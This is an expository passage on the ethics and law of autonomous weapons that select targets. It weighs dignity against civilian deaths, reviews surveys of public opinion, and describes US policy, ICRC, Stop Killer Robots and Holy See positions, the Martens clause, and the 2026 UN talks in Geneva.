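The weapon wrongs some people and saves others. A patient who accepts a humiliating operation to save his own life bears the indignity but also gets the benefit. The fighter gets no benefit from his indignity, and nobody asked him to accept it. This is a serious objection to adding up gains and losses across people, but a weaker objection to this weapon, because the fighter would have been killed anyway and what he loses is a human decision about his death. But that loss may be large for a fighter whom a soldier might have spared out of mercy.

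Soldiers and software make different mistakes, so the 8 civilians the weapon kills may not all be among the 12 whom soldiers would have killed. If 5 of them would have died in either case, the weapon saves 7 people and kills 3 who would have lived. Simpson and Müller can reply that nobody knew beforehand who these 3 would be, and that they too had a better chance of survival with the weapon. That is true only if the weapon lowered the risk to each of them, and not just the expected number of deaths overall.

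Critics also say that a rule is not a real constraint if any gain can override it. A ban on torture that an officer may ignore whenever he expects to save a life would stop almost nobody, because officers who want to torture can nearly always expect that. Similarly, if an army may use machine selection whenever it predicts fewer deaths, concern for dignity will not limit what it does. At most, this argument shows that the gain must be large and well established, not that no gain could ever be enough. Someone who holds the middle view might accept a weapon that reduced civilian deaths from 12 to 1 but not one that reduced them to 11, although it is hard to say where between these the line should fall.

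Opponents of autonomous weapons have called them indiscriminate, the charge that succeeded against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, agree that present technology cannot tell civilians from combatants, but they object to making this the main argument for a ban. They think the argument would fail if the technology improved, and that it implies machines may kill combatants as long as civilians are safe. They also think it could lead to restrictions, such as confining the weapons to the high seas, instead of a ban. They want campaigners to put human dignity first, since combatants have it too.

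They answer three objections. The first is that dignity is a moral idea, while the Geneva treaty is about the law of war. They reply that morality comes before law and that states can negotiate elsewhere. The second is that dignity is vague. They reply that "civilian" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and the law relies on both. Their reply to the third, that it makes no difference to the dead what killed them, is that a machine denies the victim recognition as a human being. They add that the effect on the society that sends the machine matters even more, because that society may lose touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier has to live with having killed. The blog essay counts sparing soldiers this guilt as a benefit.

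Rosert and Sauer are right that the argument from dignity would outlast the argument from inaccuracy. That makes it more useful to a campaign, but does not show that it is true. People who oppose a weapon only because it kills civilians by mistake should change their minds if it stops doing so. No discovery about the weapon could affect the argument from dignity, so that argument has to be convincing for other reasons.

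### Whether a person could confirm the selection

The example offers only two choices, but an army could also have the weapon propose each target and wait for a person to approve it. The person can only reject proposals, so this check should not increase civilian deaths unless the delay does, for example because a civilian walks into the area. It could raise civilian deaths per strike if reviewers rejected sound selections more readily than mistaken ones, but that seems unlikely. Simpson and Müller's second condition seems to require such a check wherever it is feasible and makes civilians safer.

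But jamming can make this check impossible. Suppose it does so in 30 of every 100 planned attacks. Expected civilian deaths then depend on what the army does in those attacks and on how good the reviewers are. The two columns below show the expected deaths if reviewers catch no mistakes and if they prevent half of the deaths in the attacks they review.

| Who selects | Civilian deaths if reviewers catch nothing | Civilian deaths if reviewers prevent half |
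|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, in every attack | 12 | 12 |
| The weapon alone, in every attack | 8 | 8 |
| A reviewer confirms, and soldiers select the targets in the jammed attacks | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| A reviewer confirms, and the weapon continues alone when jammed | 8 | 5.2 |
| A reviewer confirms, and the army abandons the jammed attacks | 5.6 | 2.8 |

Even with useless reviewers, an army that insists on a human decision still saves 2.8 of the 4 lives. With good reviewers, it does better than the weapon does alone. Letting the weapon continue alone in the jammed attacks, instead of sending soldiers, saves a further 1.2 lives per 100 attacks in either column, so insisting on a human decision loses 1.2 lives rather than 4. That loss grows with the jamming and would reach 3.6 lives if the link failed in 90 attacks out of 100. Abandoning the jammed attacks kills no civilians directly, but it leaves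 30 enemy positions in place, and their fire may kill people as well.

Reviewers who catch no mistakes would not satisfy critics, however. If they miss every mistake because they approve each picture at a glance, a human has signed off on each death without exercising any judgement. The check would then lose most of its purpose, even though the army would keep most of the gain.

Lack of time is a separate problem, and it is worst when the target is an object such as a missile, where human dignity matters least. A ship may have only seconds to stop a missile. Attacks on people seldom have to happen that fast, unless a large force is about to overrun a position. More often, time runs short because one person has too much to review. If 20 drones each find a possible target every two minutes, a single reviewer has six seconds for each target. Five reviewers would have 30 seconds for each, so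 the army could partly solve the problem by employing more people.

The dilemma arises when an army must attack people, cannot keep a link to the weapon, cannot send soldiers who would do the job as well, and cannot wait. It does not arise in the chosen-vehicle case, because the pilot has selected the target before the link fails.

### What the public thinks

Surveys usually find that most people oppose autonomous weapons. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that about 55% of American adults opposed them. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka report that about 61% of people opposed them in polls that Ipsos carried out in many countries for Human Rights Watch. Of the opponents in the 2020 Ipsos poll, 66% said that letting machines make lethal decisions would "cross a moral line", and 53% said that the machines would be unaccountable.

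Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, tested whether this opposition depends on the circumstances. Opposition weakened considerably among respondents who read that the weapons would be more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had tested only conditions that favoured the weapons, and could also have told people about civilian deaths or robots running out of control. Horowitz denied any bias in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) and pointed out that a bare question about autonomous weapons also picks up people who dislike all weapons. Both have a point, since the experiment showed that opposition can fall but did not test how far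 it might rise under other conditions.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka came closest to testing the choice between 8 deaths and 12. In June 2022 they surveyed 999 American adults through the online platform Prolific, with quotas for gender and political party. All the respondents read that the commander of a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria could attack a suspected training camp in a village with either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one, and that the strike might hit civilians by mistake. The researchers randomly divided the respondents into five groups. One group read nothing about which drone was more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents. Two groups read that the risk was equal, and one of these also read that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths. Of the last two groups, one read that the risk was somewhat higher with the remote-controlled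 drone, and the other read that it was much higher.

Only 7% of the people who read no comparison of the risks chose the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when the risks were equal, and rose another tenfold when the remote-controlled drone was somewhat riskier. These ratios imply that roughly 13% chose it at equal risk and roughly 60% when it was somewhat safer. Making it much safer produced only a small further change, which was not statistically significant. Promising that officers would be accountable also made no significant difference.

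Much of the initial opposition therefore seems to come from doubts about accuracy. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the same story without risk figures and put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the human-piloted one. But those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so accuracy was not the only concern.

A month later, 836 of the original respondents answered questions about dignity, such as whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity and whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. Those who scored higher were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the effect was weaker among people who had read that it was safer. The measure is flawed because someone who thinks that only humans may kill humans has almost rejected the weapon already. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans,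 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a pilot to do it, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. This counts against Rosert and Sauer's expectation that dignity will appeal to the public. Many people apparently share the moral objection but do not express it in terms of dignity. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka suggest that campaigners combine arguments about immorality with arguments about accidents.

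The newer *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of mistakes had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Support was highest in China.

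*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support that use, but their objection did not extend to military AI in general. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two American surveys and found that many people hold their views on autonomous weapons as moral convictions, while some attitudes depend on results, especially the protection of civilians. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions shifted once respondents imagined another country working on them.

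None of this can show whether machine selection is wrong. Majorities have approved of terrible things, and the Americans in the drone experiment were choosing how people in Nigeria would die. They had to choose one of the two drones and could not call off the strike. The reasons for their choices are also unclear. Those who switched to the safer drone may care nothing about dignity, or may think that civilians' lives outweigh it. Roughly one in three kept to the human pilot even when he was much more likely to kill civilians. They may regard dignity as an absolute bar to machine selection, or may not have believed the figures.

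Public opinion is relevant to some of the arguments. The Martens Clause appeals to the public conscience, so lawyers who rely on it need to know what the public thinks. If Sparrow is right that the disrespect in killing by robot is largely conventional, surveys are evidence about whether the convention exists. The finding that 71% saw no difference in dignity suggests that the convention is weak in the United States, at least when the alternative is a pilot who is also far away.

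## Where states and institutions draw the line

No treaty regulates autonomous weapons as a class, although some cover particular kinds, such as mines. The main proposals differ in which decisions they would leave to a human. American policy requires human judgement about the use of a weapon, but not about each target. The ICRC and many campaigners would let weapons select some kinds of object but never a person. The Holy See, the Catholic Church's governing body, rejects any machine that chooses to kill.

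### American policy

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that neither version of the directive makes clear which level is appropriate or who determines it. American officials see this flexibility as an advantage, since a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile needs different supervision from a drone over a city. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgement may concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander in the vehicle-search case could therefore satisfy the directive by carefully choosing the area, the time and the type of vehicle.

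The directive does not ban weapons that search for people, but its review rules are stricter for them. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before its first use. Weapons that defend a base or a ship under an operator's supervision can skip this review if they select only equipment, such as incoming missiles, but not if they select people.

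This policy assumes that a general intention is enough if the weapon is reliable and its users obey the law. It turns the American argument about intent into a rule and does not treat dignity as a separate ground for objection.

The policy may be about to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update is supposed to ensure that the armed forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what American policy requires.

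In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow people to stop them. He feared that weaker tests would lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. These concerns are about reliability and control, and an accurate weapon could resolve them.

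Some senators want to put the requirement into law, where a defence secretary could not change it alone. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June. The draft would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft repeats the phrase about appropriate levels of judgement, so the uncertainty about its meaning would remain.

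The Pentagon expects machines to initiate more actions. In April 2026 it revised its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how the armed forces decide what to fire at, without announcing the change. Bloomberg later obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rival countries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

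The chapter is a forecast and does not authorize the use of such a weapon. "Initiates actions" could mean more than firing, such as sending a drone to look more closely at a building. But if it includes attacks, the human would move from choosing each target to watching and perhaps intervening, an arrangement the directive already allows. The doctrine also warns that AI poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever software they use.

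A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This standard is stricter than the directive's. If it describes current practice, the Pentagon could relax that practice without changing the directive.

The AI company Anthropic, whose software the Pentagon has used in operations against Iran, fell out with the department over this question. Anthropic wanted humans to make the final decision to use force, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This objection differs from one based on dignity because better software could remove it.

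The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners want it to begin work by October 2027 and to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly. If they succeed, many more officers will have to decide what level of judgement is appropriate.

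### Objects but not people

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those that target people, and to restrict the rest. In a working paper for the last session of the Geneva experts, the ICRC (2026) described the weapons that target people as systems "designed or used to target humans directly". The word "used" matters because many sensors can find people as well as machines. A drone built to detect hot engines might also detect a group of men around a fire, and an army that used it to target people would break the rule even if the manufacturer never intended that use.

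The same paper recommends that autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out the weapon that searches for insurgents' white pickup trucks, because such a truck is a military objective only because of how it is used. The rule would apply without anyone having to establish that the army's real target was the men inside.

A weapon that searches for mortars is a harder case for the ICRC. A mortar is military by nature, but its crew stand beside it in the open, and a strike on the mortar will usually kill them. Read literally, the ICRC's position would allow such a strike if the army met the ICRC's limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians. A soldier who walks past carrying only a rifle would then have more protection from autonomous weapons than the mortar crew. The ICRC could reply, correctly, that the crew can move away from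 the mortar, but they cannot do their job from a distance.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, takes a similar position. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and to require that people keep control over the rest. In a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026), its executive director warned that autonomous weapons could undermine human dignity and the protection of civilians. Banning weapons that target people but not those that target objects does more to protect civilians than dignity, because a weapon could still target a tank and kill its crew.

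### The Holy See

The Holy See objects to machines making the decision to kill. In June 2024 Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican document on artificial intelligence from January 2025, repeats his words and his call for a prohibition on autonomous weapons, which it describes as systems that can identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. It objects that they lack the human capacity for moral judgement. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV criticised political and military leaders who avoid responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines.

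This is close to the argument that only a human may judge that a killing is justified, an argument that does not depend on how often the machine is right. Francis presumably used "choose" to mean deciding who dies when no human has judged the matter.

On that reading, the Holy See has no special objection to a drone that completes its approach to a vehicle chosen by a pilot. It would object to a weapon that finds an occupied tank by itself, because selecting the tank also determines which three or four people will die, and *Antiqua et nova* makes no exception for people in vehicles. The document's description even covers a weapon that destroys an unmanned radar, although the Pope's reason for objecting would not apply to it.

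| Proposed line | Chosen-vehicle case | Vehicle-search case | Person-search case |
|---|---|---|---|
| American directive | Allowed, as a semi-autonomous weapon | Allowed with appropriate human judgement | Allowed with appropriate human judgement |
| ICRC | Outside the proposed rules | Allowed under tight limits, if the vehicle type is military by nature | Banned |
| Stop Killer Robots | Outside the proposed rules | Allowed only with meaningful human control | Banned |
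| Holy See | No objection to the selection, since a pilot made it | Rejected, at least if the vehicle is occupied | Rejected |

All of these positions presuppose the ordinary law of war, so "allowed" never excuses an attack that would be disproportionate or indiscriminate.

### Whether the Martens clause turns dignity into law

None of the lines that exclude the person-search case is yet treaty law. Some critics think the Martens clause, which dates from 1899, already forbids such weapons. At a peace conference in The Hague that year, delegates disagreed about the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed wording to protect people in cases that the new treaty left open. The modern version of the clause bases that protection on established custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". It appears in Additional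 Protocol I and in the preamble to the convention under which the Geneva experts meet.

Critics who rely on it argue roughly as follows.

1. No treaty settles whether a machine may select a person to kill.
2. In cases that no treaty settles, the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect combatants as well as civilians.
3. The principles of humanity require respect for human dignity.
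4. A weapon that selects people to kill violates their dignity.
5. International law therefore already forbids the use of such a weapon.

Lawyers disagree most about the second step. On a narrow reading, the clause only prevents states from arguing that anything no treaty forbids is lawful. Customary law still applies, and anyone who thinks a weapon is unlawful has to point to a customary rule against it. On a middle reading, judges should also use humanity and conscience to interpret unclear rules. On the broadest reading, humanity and conscience are themselves legal standards, and a weapon that violates them is unlawful even if no other rule forbids it.

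The International Court of Justice could have decided the matter in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Britain argued for the narrow reading of the Martens Clause. Judge Shahabuddeen, dissenting, thought considerations of humanity could have legal force of their own under the clause. The court called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology, but did not explain how it works. It also did not find that the clause made every use of nuclear weapons unlawful, even though they can destroy a city, so it is hard to be confident that the clause prohibits a drone that recognises uniforms.

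The first step can also be disputed. Defenders can say that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution already govern every attack, leaving no gap for the clause to fill. Critics reply that those rules cover whom an army may attack and how much harm it may do, but not who or what may select the target. But a treaty's silence might also mean that states are free to decide. Under the narrow reading of the clause, that silence is not a prohibition, but states cannot treat it as permission either.

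Evidence about the public conscience, from surveys and UN votes, is mixed. In surveys, most people oppose autonomous weapons, but many change their minds if the weapon makes fewer mistakes. In UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states acknowledged ethical concerns about these weapons and stressed the role of humans in the use of force, but did not mention dignity. They also accepted that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances, and asked the Geneva experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". Governments sometimes negotiate treaties to confirm existing law, but a call for new rules is at least weak evidence that they do not think the existing ones settle the matter.

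The clause therefore seems too uncertain to make the dignity objection legally binding by itself. Critics can still use it to answer anyone who says that a weapon must be lawful because no treaty mentions it, and states can cite it as a legal tradition if they decide to write a ban.

### The text agreed in September 2026

The Geneva experts began work in 2024 on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument and adopted the elements by consensus in the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. The elements are not a treaty and are not binding.

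Much of the argument was about how to describe the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described them as combinations of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention. Israel welcomed the addition of "with lethal force" in a later version. Some delegations worried that the description would be too narrow if it left out fire-and-forget missiles, which guide themselves after launch.

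They also had to settle whether the description covers a weapon when a person chooses some of the targets' features in advance. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that it does if people give the weapon a category of targets and the weapon determines which objects in that category to identify, select and engage. He distinguished this from a case in which people choose the targets more specifically. This closely resembles the American distinction between a type of tank and a particular group of tanks. Both search cases fall under the chair's description, but the drone in the chosen-vehicle case probably does not.

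The chair later summarised the agreed elements in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They affirm that the law of war applies, require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with it, and include measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The people involved must also be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. A commander can meet these requirements by judging the area and the target type in advance, so the text does not clearly demand a human decision about each target.

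Several provisions were cut from the draft. On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" might make existing obligations look optional.

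In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch lists other changes that weakened the text and blames Russia and the United States, among others. States removed references to design and development, to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to ethical considerations. They also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war.

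The last two changes matter most for dignity. States that want a future instrument to include the dignity objection have lost the obvious passage to build on. Heyns's argument that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary also comes from human rights law, which a text confined to the law of war would leave out. The removal of "reliability" is more surprising, because the American case for these weapons depends on reliability. American negotiators may not have wanted an international standard for it. Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (The Straits Times) that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement and, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding rules.

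The July draft did not include the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wanted, and the ICRC was still asking states for one in late November. The experts' approach applies the same requirements to a weapon that searches for tanks as to one that searches for men with rifles, unless one of them cannot be used lawfully at all. In this respect it is closer to the American position than to the ICRC's.

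Russia's position is even further from the ICRC's. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law is sufficient, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the text as a basis for negotiations.

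### The November conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, including 70 parties to the convention. Those 70 are a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but the parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

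The parties' review conference in Geneva ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible, though the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and reminded states that 163 of them had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

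Some delegations rejected the word "negotiation", so the parties compromised on "elaboration" in the mandate, according to Digi24's *ONU a convenit să elaboreze reguli pentru armele autonome letale*, a Romanian report based on news agencies. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil's ambassador remarked that some countries have power and others have the majority.

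The parties must still agree on which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. Any binding protocol they adopt would apply only to the states that join it. A ban on weapons that search for people could therefore become law for most countries without binding several of the armies most likely to build them.
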